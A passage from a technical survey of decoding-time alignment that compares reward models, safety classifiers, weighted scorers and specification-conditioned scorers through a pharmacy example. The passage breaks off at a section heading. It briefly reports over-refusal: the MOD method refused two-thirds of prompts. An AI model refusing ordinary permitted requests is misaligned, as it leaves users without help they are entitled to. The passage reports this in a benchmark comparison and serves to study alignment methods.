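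The base model answers each prompt several times, and people label the answers or compare them in pairs. If the base model rarely breaks the rule, the data will contain too few violations to learn from. To get more violations, Zhang and colleagues also collected answers from a version of GPT-4o they had fine-tuned to stop refusing. In the most useful pairs, the two answers differ only in what the rule covers. If every violation in the data contains "mg" and no compliant answer does, the reward model may learn to penalise "mg" and then mark down quotations from the leaflet.

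Training uses the Bradley–Terry loss, and its scale varies widely. For ARGS, Khanov and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on 112,000 comparisons and reached 74.58% validation accuracy. The three scorers that Huang and colleagues used in DeAL had only 125 million parameters each.

Validation prompts must not appear in the training data, and the pharmacy should report the results separately for each rule. With 300 pairs, a measured accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so ten rules at that precision require about 3,000 labelled pairs for validation alone. The operator then has to recalibrate the decoder for the new scores.

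#### One reward model per category

A reward model can also learn from examples of good responses, without anyone judging pairs of responses. Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment*, introduced DR-IRL, which trains a separate reward model for each of seven categories of harm, including insults, physical harm and privacy. They took 1,000 harmful instructions per category and had a language model write a few words of reasoning and a refusal for each instruction. Training pushes the score of the written refusal above the score of the language model's own reply.

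The resulting reward models scored the written refusal higher than the model's own reply in 91.1% of test pairs. This is probably an easier test than the one for ARGS, because a refusal and an answer to a harmful question usually look very different. All the demonstrations are refusals, so the data has no examples of risky requests that a specification allows. Cheng and colleagues used the reward models to fine-tune a language model with reinforcement learning, but a decoder could use the same kind of score.

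### Why one scorer cannot serve conflicting rules

A reward function $r(x,y)$ has no input for the specification, so it scores a response to a given prompt the same under every specification. If two specifications rank a pair of responses in opposite ways, the function cannot match both rankings.

Among the specifications that Jiang and colleagues use are one for film production and one for language learning. The film studio allows scenes of fraud and embezzlement, provided the story shows the culprit being punished. The language-learning service forbids profanity but has no rule about fraud. Suppose a user of either service asks for a short dialogue between two accountants, one of whom has stolen from a client:

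| Response | Film studio | Language-learning service |
|---|---|---|
| A: the accountants swear, and the thief goes to prison | complies | violates |
| B: nobody swears, and the thief keeps the money | violates | complies |

Let $a=r(x,A)$ and $b=r(x,B)$. The studio needs $a>b$ and the language-learning service needs $b>a$, which cannot both hold. Separate cut-offs lead to the same contradiction, because the studio's would have to satisfy $a\ge c_1>b$ and the other service's $b\ge c_2>a$. A different positive weight changes the size of the gap between the scores but not its sign. A negative weight would reverse this pair, but it would also reverse every pair on which the two services agree.

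The proof assumes that both services receive the same prompt. If the studio's users always mentioned a screenplay, a single reward model could learn to apply the studio's rules to those prompts and the other service's rules to the rest. The operator could also paste the specification into the prompt, but a reward model trained without specifications has not learned to use one.

#### Pooling the labels

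Developers might try to avoid the conflict by training one reward model on both services' labels. Suppose that 80% of the labels on such pairs come from the studio and 20% from the language-learning service, and that all the labellers apply their own rules correctly. If $\Delta=a-b$ is the gap between the scores, the expected Bradley–Terry loss is

$$L(\Delta)=-0.8\log\sigma(\Delta)-0.2\log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

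Its derivative is $\sigma(\Delta)-0.8$, so the loss is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta)=0.8$, which gives

$$\Delta=\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2}=\ln 4\approx1.39.$$

The pooled reward model therefore ranks A above B for both services, which is wrong for every such pair in the language-learning service. If the decoder samples from the tilted distribution, the odds of A against B are four times those under the base model with $\beta=1$, and 16 times with $\beta=0.5$. On these prompts, the language-learning service would be better off with no steering. Collecting more labels in the same proportions only brings the estimated reward gap closer to $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. The pooled model also favors A less strongly than the studio's labels warrant, since training on those labels alone would produce a gap well above 1.39.

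An overall accuracy figure can hide this. If the labels conflict on one pair in ten and the reward model ranks all the other pairs correctly, it agrees with 98% of the pooled labels and 90% of the language-learning service's labels, but with none of the service's labels on the conflicting pairs.

Using one reward model for several rules may make the fine-tuned model less safe even when the rules do not conflict. When Cheng and colleagues replaced their seven reward models with one, the fine-tuned model's score on StrongReject, a test with harmful requests, fell from 0.936 to 0.918. Its refusal rate on toxic prompts from real conversations fell from 74.2% to 71.5%. They attribute the drops to interference between the categories, although the version with seven reward models also used about 20% more computation.

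A scorer for the wrong objective can do much more damage. When Huang and colleagues steered MPT-7B-instruct with their helpfulness scorer, the share of helpful responses rose from 0.33 to 0.77, but the share of harmless responses to HarmfulQ's malicious questions fell from 0.43 to 0.20. The samples were probably small, but a drop is to be expected, since a helpful answer to a malicious question is usually harmful.

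### What each kind of change requires

Many changes to a specification do not create a conflict of this kind, and some need no training at all.

| Change | Example at the pharmacy | What the operator replaces | New training labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter limit on the same violations | Tolerate fewer dose recommendations | Threshold or cost budget | None |
| Different balance between objectives | Give more weight to safety relative to helpfulness | Weight $\lambda$ | None |
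| Rule that a program can check | Include the pharmacy's phone number in every answer about side effects | Programmatic check | None |
| New category | Do not discuss other customers' prescriptions | An extra reward model, or the old one retrained | For the new category |
| Reversed rule | Forbid leaflet quotations that were allowed | The reward model | For every comparison that the rule decides |
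| New base model | Move to a larger language model | Decoder settings, and any value function | None for a reward model |

Every row still requires a new test on held-out prompts. A new base model makes different mistakes, so even an unchanged reward model may have to score responses unlike any in its training data.

Programmatic checks can work well where they apply. Huang and colleagues asked language models for sentences containing a given set of words. They wrote a scorer that needed no labels and accepted a sentence only if every word appeared in some form. With Falcon-7B-instruct, steering raised the share of sentences containing all the words from 62% to 80%.

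For a new category, the pharmacy can leave the old cost model alone and train a second one for privacy. The decoder then uses

$$r(x,y)-\lambda_1c_{\text{dose}}(x,y)-\lambda_2c_{\text{privacy}}(x,y).$$

Training a separate cost model for privacy requires only privacy labels, and the old cost model still works. But the decoder has to run another network for each score, and the operator has another weight to set. Rules that connect the two categories also become harder to handle. For example, a pharmacy might let a parent ask about a child's prescription but still forbid dose recommendations in the answer.

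Reversing a rule makes some of the old data wrong. Suppose labellers preferred a leaflet quotation to a referral in 500 of the pharmacy's 10,000 comparisons, and the new rules forbid such quotations. Those 500 labels have to change, but a comparison normally records only which response the labeller chose, not why, so staff might have to reread all 10,000 to find them. Keeping the old reward model and adding a penalty for quotations could work, but the penalty would have to outweigh any reward the old model still gives them.

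Zhang and colleagues build training data without this search. They label each response with the categories of risk it contains and whether it addresses the request, then calculate the preference from the specification. A response gets an error of 0.1 for each allowed category, 3 for each forbidden category and 1 if it doesn't address the request. The preferred response is the one with the lower error, provided it contains nothing forbidden.

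Applied to the pharmacy, with "quotes a dose from the leaflet" as a category, the method gives:

| Response | Error while quotations are allowed | Error once they are forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes the leaflet | 0.1 | 3 |
| Only refers the customer to the pharmacist | 1 | 1 |

The preference reverses without anyone rereading the responses. The reward model still needs retraining on the recalculated pairs, but the pharmacy needs no new labels. Recalculating works only for rules that combine existing categories. With eight categories there are $2^8=256$ sets of permissions, but none can express the film studio's rule that fraud is allowed only if the story shows the punishment. That rule would require a new label for whether the punishment appears.

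#### Counting the models

A value function is tied to one base model, but a reward model is not. An operator with ten specifications and four base models would therefore need either ten reward models or forty value functions, if it learns each separately. From there, an eleventh specification would require one more reward model or four more value functions, while a fifth base model would require ten more value functions but no new reward models.

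These counts are upper limits, because some specifications may differ only in their weights or programmatic checks. They also leave out calibration, and even the operator with ten reward models must calibrate and test forty combinations of reward model and base model.

### Fixed-policy classifiers on unfamiliar rules

The pharmacy could try an existing safety classifier instead of training a new model. Many, including Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B and Google's ShieldGemma-9B, are fixed-policy classifiers, which developers train on one list of forbidden categories. An operator can include a list of categories in the input, but Jiang and colleagues report that changing this list has little effect on LlamaGuard-3-8B's output.

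Their comparison uses the F1 score. Precision $P$ is the share of flagged responses that really break the rules, and recall $R$ is the share of violations that the classifier flags. F1 combines them:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

If there are 100 violations and a classifier flags 80 responses, 60 of them correctly, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60 and F1 is 0.67. F1 is never lower than the smaller of the two, and it equals 1 only if both do. It also depends on how common violations are. A classifier that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.67 if half the responses are violations and 0.89 if four-fifths are.

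The comparison includes three tests with increasingly unfamiliar rules. WildGuardMix uses a general idea of harm, similar to what these classifiers learned in training. Its test set has 1,725 human-labelled items.

CoSApien, by Zhang and colleagues, has five specifications, for a game developer, a public prosecutor's office, a publisher of children's books in Arab and Islamic regions, a language-learning service and a film production company. Two professional red-teamers, who specialise in provoking failures, drafted ten scenarios and narrowed them to these five. Each has 40 hand-written prompts, and two independent specialists reviewed the result. The rules can be fine-grained. For example, the game developer allows blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs. CoSApien doesn't include responses, so Jiang and colleagues used Mistral-7B-Instruct, an older model with little safety training,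 to generate them for the classifiers to judge.

*DynaGuard* (2025) introduces a classifier for user-defined policies and a dataset called DynaBench. DynaBench contains multi-turn conversations, and the rules in its test set do not appear in its training set. Some of its policies exceed the 8,192-token context window of Jiang and colleagues' model. Some cases require several steps of reasoning or contain contradictory rules.

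| F1 | WildGuardMix | CoSApien | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 0.950 | 0.840 | 0.131 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 0.951 | 0.869 | 0.382 |

Both classifiers do worse as the rules become less familiar, and very badly on DynaBench. LlamaGuard's score there means its precision or recall was at most 13%. Low recall seems more likely because, as Jiang and colleagues note, DynaBench conversations less often violate commonsense safety. A classifier trained to detect violence and hate speech would miss most violations of, say, a company's refund policy.

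Jiang and colleagues compiled these figures while presenting a competing scorer, and the tests differ in more than their policies. DynaBench conversations are longer, and a violation can occur in any turn. Jiang and colleagues copied DynaBench results from *DynaGuard* where available and ran the remaining models with their own procedure, so the models may not all have been tested under the same conditions. Still, length and complexity are unlikely to explain the whole drop, because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general chat model about the size of LlamaGuard, scored 0.734 on DynaBench.

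The drop on CoSApien is harder to interpret. CoSApien has only 200 items, so the three-point difference between the classifiers could easily be chance. Some of the drop may also come from a badly placed cut-off. Jiang and colleagues report the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises performance over all cut-offs. For LlamaGuard it falls only from 0.983 on WildGuardMix to 0.953 on CoSApien, and for ShieldGemma from 0.979 to 0.925. These figures depend partly on how common violations are, but they suggest that the classifiers still rank many CoSApien responses correctly. Best-of-N needs only a good ranking, so it might work better with these classifiers than the F1 scores suggest.

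Another experiment by Jiang and colleagues changes the rule while keeping the conversation the same. They wrote a stricter and a more lenient version of a safety category and checked whether each classifier gave the same response a lower safety score under the stricter one. Guessing would be right half the time. LlamaGuard was right 65% of the time on conversations from BeaverTails and 53% on those from WildGuardMix, while ShieldGemma was right 64% and 58% of the time. Some of the pairs contain errors. Two of the researchers checked 100 of them and agreed with the intended order in 85%. Even so, accuracy this close to 50% suggests that the classifiers make little use of a rule's wording.

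A weak classifier can also be a poor training signal. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct for the children's publisher, whose rules forbid any mention of alcohol. One version used LlamaGuard as the safety reward. When asked for a story about teenagers in a bar, that version wrote one in which the teenagers get tipsy.

An existing classifier may work for some of the pharmacy's rules but not others. It may well detect answers that help a customer harm someone, but it would probably let through a polite and medically correct dose recommendation, which is not harmful in the ordinary sense. A few hundred labelled responses would be enough to test this, and the pharmacy will need them for validation whichever scorer it chooses.

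### Whether small scorers make retraining cheap

Retraining may seem to require little computation if the scorer is as small as the ones in DeAL. Even with larger scorers, the extra computation can be modest. Cheng and colleagues report that moving from one reward model to seven raised their total from about 100 GPU-hours to about 120. If the rest of the run took the same number of GPU-hours, each of the six extra models took a little over three. The paper calls this overhead modest in its results but computationally expensive in its limitations, where it adds that finer or changing categories would increase the overhead further.

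A new reward model requires new annotations as well as computation. According to Jiang and colleagues, the usual response to a new rule is to collect annotations, retrain the reward model and repeat RLHF. Decoding-time alignment avoids only the last step. At one minute per comparison, the 112,000 comparisons behind the ARGS reward model would take one person about 1,870 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. The pharmacy could manage with fewer, but would probably need at least the 2,000 or so that Gao and colleagues found necessary. Their results suggest that extra computation is a poor substitute for labels.

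Suppose the pharmacy collects 5,000 comparisons for training and 3,000 for validation, and two pharmacists judge each one to catch mistakes. If each judgment takes a minute, the training data takes 167 hours of their time and the validation data another 100. The few GPU-hours add little to the cost of this labor. Crowd workers would be cheaper than pharmacists but might not notice that a dose is wrong for a child.

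By avoiding retraining, the pharmacy could save at most the 167 hours and the delay that comes with them. Even a scorer that needed no training on its rules would require the 100 hours of validation, because the pharmacy would still have to test whether the scorer applies them correctly. The saving may not be worth much for a specification that changes once every few years. It would be far more useful to an operator that serves dozens of customers with their own rules, or has to react to a new kind of attack within a day.

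Training its own reward model lets an operator keep its objective private from the developer of the language model. Huang and colleagues point out that an operator may want this, for example because it trained the reward model on confidential data. A hospital with labelled patient conversations might prefer to train a small reward model on its own computers even if a general one were available.

### Labels generated from the written policy

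The most obvious way to reduce the cost of labelling is to have a language model do it. The developer gives the model the written policy, a prompt and a response, and asks which rules the response breaks. Zhang and colleagues built 122,000 preference pairs this way from about 40,000 prompts. GPT-4o identified the risk categories in each response and judged whether it addressed the request, and a program calculated the preferences from those labels. The researchers used the pairs to fine-tune a language model, but the same kind of data could train a reward model.

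Random errors in such labels do much less harm than systematic ones. If the labelling model picks the wrong response in 10% of similar pairs, the formula from the pooling example gives a gap of $\ln 9\approx2.2$ in favour of the right one. The ranking is still correct, although the reward model needs more data to learn it. But if the labelling model systematically treats every mention of a dose as unsafe, it will mark most leaflet quotations as violations, and the reward model will learn to do the same. More labels from the same source would only reinforce the mistake.

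Systematic errors are likely where a specification departs from common safety norms. Jiang and colleagues write that there is no reliable way to create accurate labels for unconventional policies. When they had a language model write more lenient versions of safety rules, some versions did not allow what they were supposed to, possibly because of the model's own safety training. Jiang and colleagues used a statistical test to discard unreliable pairs. Cheng and colleagues warn that their partly synthetic data may miss cultural nuances and rare kinds of attack.

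Automatic labels can contain such errors even when people agree with most of them. In a check of 600 of Zhang and colleagues' test prompts, people agreed with 89.8% of the automatic category labels. Those labels sorted prompts into broad categories, and labelling responses under a detailed rule may be harder. If most of the errors involved one rule, a reward model trained on the labels could get that rule almost entirely wrong. The pharmacy should therefore check the labels separately for each rule and concentrate on allowed responses that resemble violations.

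Synthetic labels could cut most of the 167 hours of labelling for training, but the pharmacists would still have to do the validation. If the labelling model passes their checks, the pharmacy could also use it directly as the scorer during decoding, instead of training a reward model. That would be slower and more expensive per response than using a small reward model, but when the rules changed, the pharmacy would just edit the text of the rules and validate again.

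## Reweighting and swapping existing reward models

An operator that already has several reward models can sometimes meet a changed specification by combining them differently. Huang described this as the aim of multi-objective alignment, in which the language model stays frozen and the operator can adjust the weights on several reward functions for each use.

The simplest combination of $K$ scorers is a weighted sum,

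$$r_w(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,r_k(x,y),\qquad w_k\ge 0,\quad\sum_k w_k=1,$$

which the decoder uses in place of a single reward. LARA's price $\lambda$ is a similar weight on a safety cost.

### What a weighted sum can do

Huang and colleagues tried several weightings of DeAL's separate harmlessness and helpfulness scorers on MPT-7B-instruct. Annotators judged what share of the responses was harmless or helpful:

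| Harmlessness weight | Helpfulness weight | HarmfulQ, harmless | HH-RLHF, harmless | HH-RLHF, helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.77 |

The fourth pair of weights adds up to only 0.75, which may be a misprint. The first and last rows each use a single scorer, and changing the weights moves the results between these extremes without any retraining. Giving helpfulness a quarter of the weight seems to improve helpfulness without worsening the HarmfulQ result. But if each figure is based on about 30 responses, that gain is only three responses.

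The scorer trained on both sets of comparisons did better overall than any of the weighted sums, reaching 1.00, 0.67 and 0.67 on the three tests. The weighted sum that matched its helpfulness scored only 0.43 on HarmfulQ. Weighted sums probably do worse because they trade helpfulness for harmlessness at the same rate on every prompt, whereas a jointly trained scorer can learn to reward detailed answers to ordinary questions and refusals of malicious ones. However, joint training fixes the balance between the two objectives, so the operator can no longer adjust it by changing a weight.

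A weighted sum can also miss a sensible compromise. Suppose the pharmacy's decoder has three candidates. A dose recommendation scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a leaflet quotation scores 0.45 on both, and a referral to the pharmacist scores 0 and 1. If helpfulness has weight $w$ and safety has weight $1-w$, the totals are $w$, 0.45 and $1-w$. Either $w$ or $1-w$ is at least 0.5, so no weighting selects the quotation. Huang and colleagues mention piecewise functions as an alternative to linear sums. For example, the decoder could select the quotation by choosing the most helpful candidate with a safety score of at least 0.4.

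### Putting scorers on the same scale

Equal weights give two scorers equal influence only if their scores vary by the same amount. For a given set of candidates, let $m_k$ and $s_k$ be the mean and standard deviation of scorer $k$'s scores, and let $z_k(y)$ be the number of standard deviations by which response $y$ exceeds the mean. Then

$$\sum_k w_k r_k(x,y)=\sum_k w_k s_k\,z_k(y)+\sum_k w_k m_k .$$

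The last sum is the same for every candidate, so scorer $k$'s influence on the ranking is proportional to $w_ks_k$. With equal weights, a scorer with a standard deviation of 4 has eight times the influence of one with a standard deviation of 0.5.

Suppose the pharmacy's helpfulness and privacy scorers have these standard deviations and means of zero, and a customer asks what a neighbour is taking. A response that reveals the prescription is one standard deviation above average on helpfulness and two below on privacy, so its raw scores are 4 and −1. A response that declines scores 0 on helpfulness and 0.5 on privacy. With weights of 0.5 each, the totals are 1.5 and 0.25, so the decoder reveals the prescription. Weights of 1/9 and 8/9 give the scorers equal influence, and the totals become −0.44 and 0.44, so the decoder declines.

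Reward models' scores can differ in scale because labellers find some objectives easier to judge. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if labellers prefer one kind of response 98% of the time, the score gap is 3.9; at 62%, it is 0.49. A scorer trained on more consistent labels therefore tends to dominate the sum, whether or not its objective matters more to the operator.

Normalisation within the batch of candidates removes the difference in scale. The decoder replaces each score with

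$$\hat r_k(y_i)=\frac{r_k(x,y_i)-m_k}{s_k+\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Doubling all of a scorer's outputs, or adding 10 to them, then has almost no effect on the weighted sum.

But standardizing scores within each batch discards useful information. Privacy scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do scores of 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00, whose differences may be only noise. If every candidate reveals the prescription, the least bad one still gets a positive score. An operator could instead measure each scorer's mean and standard deviation once, on a large set of ordinary responses, and use those values for every batch. Small differences would then stay small, and a batch of uniformly bad candidates would still score badly.

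Equal influence may also be undesirable if some scorers are less accurate than others. In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model with a separate output for each of ten safety rules, using about 70,000 response pairs that a language model had rated under every rule. Rules with higher-entropy (more evenly spread) ratings were worse at predicting human preferences, and the correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.93. They therefore weighted each rule in proportion to $e^{-H_k/2}$, where $H_k$ is the entropy of rule $k$'s ratings. A rule with five equally common ratings has an entropy of 1.61. A rule that gives 90% of responses one rating and 10% another has an entropy of 0.33, so it gets 1.9 times the weight.

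These weights require no further training, but they depend only on how the ratings are spread, not on the operator's priorities. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a scorer that gives every response the same rating has zero entropy but cannot rank them.

### Swiss-Knife's interchangeable scorers

Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026), in *Swiss-Knife*, combine batch normalisation with scorers that an operator can swap while the system is running. Each scorer is a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that a program can switch on or off in a frozen language model. They train one adapter per objective by direct preference optimisation. A model trained this way contains an implicit reward, which depends on how much more probable it makes a response than the original model does. For a candidate $c$ of $L$ tokens, Swiss-Knife uses

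$$r_k(x,c)=\frac{b}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log\frac{\pi_k(c_t\mid x,c_{<t})}{\pi_B(c_t\mid x,c_{<t})},$$

where $\pi_B$ is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, $\pi_k$ is the same model with adapter $k$ switched on, and $b$ is a constant from training.

A separate 3-billion-parameter model, the drafter, writes the text. At each step, it proposes seven short continuations. Swiss-Knife scores them with adapters for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, normalises the scores within the batch and adds them up with the operator's weights. It then compares the candidates in pairs. If two candidates are equally fluent, the probability that $i$ beats $j$ is

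$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the weighted score, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ is an uncertainty. The uncertainty is high when the adapted model gives even its most probable next tokens a low probability. A lead of 1 means a 92% chance of winning if both uncertainties are 0.5, but only 64% if both are 2.

Fluency, measured by the drafter's probabilities, accounts for half of the score difference in each comparison. Swiss-Knife compares the candidates over five rounds and adjusts their ratings as in chess. It then samples the winner from a softmax that combines the ratings with the adapters' scores and a penalty for uncertainty.

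The uncertainty estimates seem to make every comparison less decisive without identifying which scores are unreliable, so they do less than this design suggests. Karmakar and colleagues found that shuffling the estimates at random among the candidates barely changed the results, while setting them all to zero made the results slightly worse.

#### Results against other methods

The main test used 120 prompts, 40 for each objective, with seven weightings. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored quality, safety and honesty. The balanced score is the harmonic mean of these three scores, which falls sharply if any of them is low.

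| Method | Quality | Safety | Honesty | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss-Knife | 0.800 | 0.964 | 0.677 | 0.797 |
| Unsteered 7B model | 0.696 | 0.975 | 0.651 | 0.750 |
| Best-of-7 | 0.674 | 0.977 | 0.651 | 0.742 |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.650 | 0.964 | 0.602 | 0.708 |
| ARGS | 0.607 | 0.972 | 0.586 | 0.685 |
| MOD | 0.348 | 0.991 | 0.410 | 0.474 |

Rewarded Soups averages the adapters' weights, and MOD mixes the adapted models' next-token probabilities. MOD scored highest on safety but refused two-thirds of the prompts.

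Swiss-Knife's gain came from quality and honesty, while safety fell slightly. The unsteered model had the second-best balanced score, so all the other steering methods lowered that score. Tuning may explain part of Swiss-Knife's lead, because its settings came from a search on each objective and the other methods used published defaults. The drafter may also explain part of it, because Swiss-Knife's text comes from the instruction-tuned 3B drafter, while the unsteered baseline is the 7B model. Without a test of the drafter alone, it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from steering.

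Normalisation did make a large difference. On half of the prompts, switching it off lowered the balanced score from 0.741 to 0.524. The honesty score fell most, and the safety score hardly changed. The adapters' scores had median standard deviations of 0.0050 for harmlessness, 0.0035 for helpfulness and 0.0008 for honesty, so without normalisation, equal weights gave honesty only about 9% of the influence. The experiment also removed the normalisation between the adapters' scores and the tournament ratings, so the differences in scale among the adapters may not explain the whole drop.

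Even with normalisation, the weights gave the operator little control. Moving all the weight from helpfulness to harmlessness raised safety only from 0.955 to 0.973. Putting all of it on honesty gave an honesty score of 0.649, below the 0.694 that two mixed weightings reached. The correlation between the requested weights and the resulting scores was 0.21, which is not statistically significant with so few weightings. DeAL's sweep had a much wider range. The range may be narrower here because an instruction-tuned drafter rarely proposes seven continuations that differ much in safety.

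Swiss-Knife can switch to another adapter in 0.05 milliseconds, and changing the weights takes no measurable time. But it generates 2.13 tokens per second, compared with 24.5 for the unsteered model, so a 128-token response takes a minute instead of about five seconds. It always accepts one of the seven candidates, even if all of them are harmful. Karmakar and colleagues suggest removing candidates above a harmfulness threshold before the final draw.

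#### What the stability theorem assumes

Karmakar and colleagues also prove that pairwise comparison limits the effect of errors in the scores. Suppose each score is wrong by at most $\delta$. If the decoder always takes the highest score, an error just over half the gap between the top two candidates can reverse the choice. If it compares every pair and samples from a softmax of the ratings at temperature $T$, the probability of selecting any given candidate changes by at most

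$$\frac{2(N-1)\,\ell}{T\,s_{\min}}\;\delta .$$

Here $N$ is the number of candidates, $\ell$ is the steepest slope of the comparison function (0.40 for $\Phi$) and $s_{\min}$ is the smallest combined uncertainty of any pair. With seven candidates, $T=8$ and $s_{\min}=1$, an error of 0.1 changes the probabilities by at most 6 percentage points.

The theorem assumes that errors affect only the scores, not the uncertainties or the set of candidates, and that every candidate is compared with every other. Swiss-Knife's actual tournament has only five rounds, and it standardises the ratings before the softmax, which can magnify small differences.

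The softmax alone would provide this kind of stability. One step of the proof implies that a plain softmax over the raw scores changes by at most $\delta/T$, or 1.25 percentage points in the example. Stability also doesn't make the choice good, since picking a candidate at random would be perfectly stable.

### Learning the weights from a few examples

An operator can also infer the weights from labelled examples instead of setting them by hand. In *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) train a reward model with 100 small output layers, or heads. All the heads are trained on the same comparisons, but each has a different fixed random network added to its output. The heads can therefore score responses differently where the training data doesn't determine which is better. They add only 0.03% to the size of a 2-billion-parameter model.

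To adapt the ensemble, the operator labels a few new pairs and counts the number $E_k$ that head $k$ ranks incorrectly. The new weights are

$$w_k=\frac{e^{-E_k}}{\sum_j e^{-E_j}} .$$

Each additional mistake divides a head's weight by about 2.7, so a head with no mistakes counts 7.4 times as much as one with two. The reward model has to process the examples only once, and its parameters don't change.

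On RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with known preferences, the equally weighted 2B ensemble was 87.1% accurate. Accuracy fell to 86.5% with one labelled example per dataset, then rose to 88.5% with five and 89.7% with ten. The original reward model, without the extra heads, reached 88.4%. When Lee and colleagues used the weights for best-of-N on a summarisation task, 16 examples raised the win rate over a random choice from 61.4% to 63.5%.

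Reweighting improved accuracy much less than fine-tuning did when the target was further from the original objective. Reweighting the ensemble for harmlessness raised its accuracy on harmlessness comparisons from 50.9% to 57.7%, about 30% of the way to the 73.3% reached by fine-tuning the reward model on such comparisons. But the reweighted ensemble was still 64.2% accurate on helpfulness, while fine-tuning reduced that accuracy to 32.1%.

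With only five examples, luck strongly affects how well a head scores. A head that ranks 60% of pairs correctly has about an 8% chance of getting all five right, so several of 100 such heads could have perfect scores. Lee and colleagues also state that reweighting cannot recover a target outside the range the heads cover. They found no improvement on four datasets from WILDS, a benchmark of real-world changes in data, and suspect that the heads did not cover the new conditions.

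### Reward models that take the weights as input

GenARM's autoregressive reward models can also share control of the next token. With one reward model $\pi_k$ per objective, the decoder samples from

$$\tilde\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})\prod_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k(v\mid x,y_{<t})^{w_k/\beta}.$$

For five objectives, it has to run five reward models at every token. *PARM* replaces them with a single preference-aware reward model that takes the weights $w$ as an input. It adds a correction $B\,M(w)\,A$ to the network's weight matrices, where $A$ and $B$ are learned and $M(w)$ is a small square matrix, part of which depends on $w$. When the operator changes $w$, a linear layer recomputes that part, and the reward model's scores change without retraining.

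Joint training also addresses a weakness of separate reward models. *PARM* argues that because each one learns without information about the others, their combined output may not match the balance the user requested. In its experiments, a 7-billion-parameter reward model steered a frozen 65-billion-parameter model.

*UniARM* turns a short description of each objective into a vector and averages these vectors using the operator's weights. The averaged vector scales and shifts features that all the objectives share. On a safety task, the paper reports an 18.5% improvement in hypervolume, a measure of the quality and range of the available trade-offs. UniARM trains on a fixed list of objectives with preference labels for each, so it has not learned to interpret a description that an operator writes for a new objective. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) likewise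 starts with one autoregressive reward model per objective and lets the user set only their relative importance.

### Changing the trade-off or the objective

All these methods can change the trade-off between objectives that the scorers already measure. They cannot add an objective that none of them measures. Suppose the pharmacy has scorers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and now forbids its assistant to recommend a brand when a cheaper generic exists. Two responses are identical except for the product they name:

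| Response | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends branded ibuprofen | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Recommends generic ibuprofen | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The weighted sums are equal for any choice of weights, so no weighting can enforce the rule. If the helpfulness scorer slightly preferred the brand, non-negative weights could at best leave the responses tied, by giving helpfulness zero weight. In general, if every scorer rates one response at least as high as another, so does every weighted sum with non-negative weights. Normalisation does not help because it preserves each scorer's ranking, and a negative weight on helpfulness would favour unhelpful answers to other questions.

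Karmakar and colleagues call the set of adapters and their weights the "alignment specification" and emphasise that an operator can edit it while the system is running. But the operator cannot add a new rule just by writing it. To add the rule about brands, the pharmacy would still need to collect new comparisons, train a new adapter and run a validation test. The 0.05 milliseconds covers only the switch to an existing adapter.

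Swapping is more useful when an operator alternates between known specifications. A company could train one adapter for pharmacy customers and another for hospital doctors, then choose between them for each request. The two adapters could rank the same pair of responses in opposite orders, which a single fixed reward function cannot do. However, if either group's rules changed in a way its adapter had not learned, the company would have to train a replacement.

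The pharmacy can test whether reweighting is enough before paying for a new scorer. Its staff could label 100 pairs of responses that differ only in whether they obey the new rule, then use 50 pairs to fit the weights with the Bradley–Terry loss. Fitting three weights takes far less data than training a reward model. If the fitted weights rank 36% to 64% of the other 50 pairs correctly, they could be no better than guessing, and the pharmacy probably needs a new scorer. If they rank nearly all of them correctly, reweighting may be enough, provided the new weights still pass the tests for the old rules.

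## Reward models that read the specification at inference time

A specification-conditioned reward model takes the text of the specification, $p$, as a third input, so its score is $r(x,y,p)$ instead of $r(x,y)$. When the pharmacy adds its rule about cheaper generics, it edits $p$ without changing the reward model's weights.

The extra input removes the contradiction between the film studio and the language-learning service. The studio, with specification $p_1$, needs response A to score above B, and the language-learning service, with $p_2$, needs the reverse:

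$$r(x,A,p_1)>r(x,B,p_1),\qquad r(x,B,p_2)>r(x,A,p_2).$$

These four scores are for different inputs, so one function can satisfy both conditions. Developers can also pool the two services' labels, because training can fit a separate gap for each specification instead of the single gap of 1.39 that suited only the studio.

But training can easily produce a model that takes the specification $p$ as input and mostly ignores it. Suppose that ordinary ideas of harm give the right label for 95% of the training examples. A model that recognises ordinary harm and ignores the specification is then right 95% of the time, and only the other 5% of examples train it to use the text. LlamaGuard-3-8B behaves much like this. Its output barely changes when an operator edits its list of categories.

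### How CSRM learns to use the text

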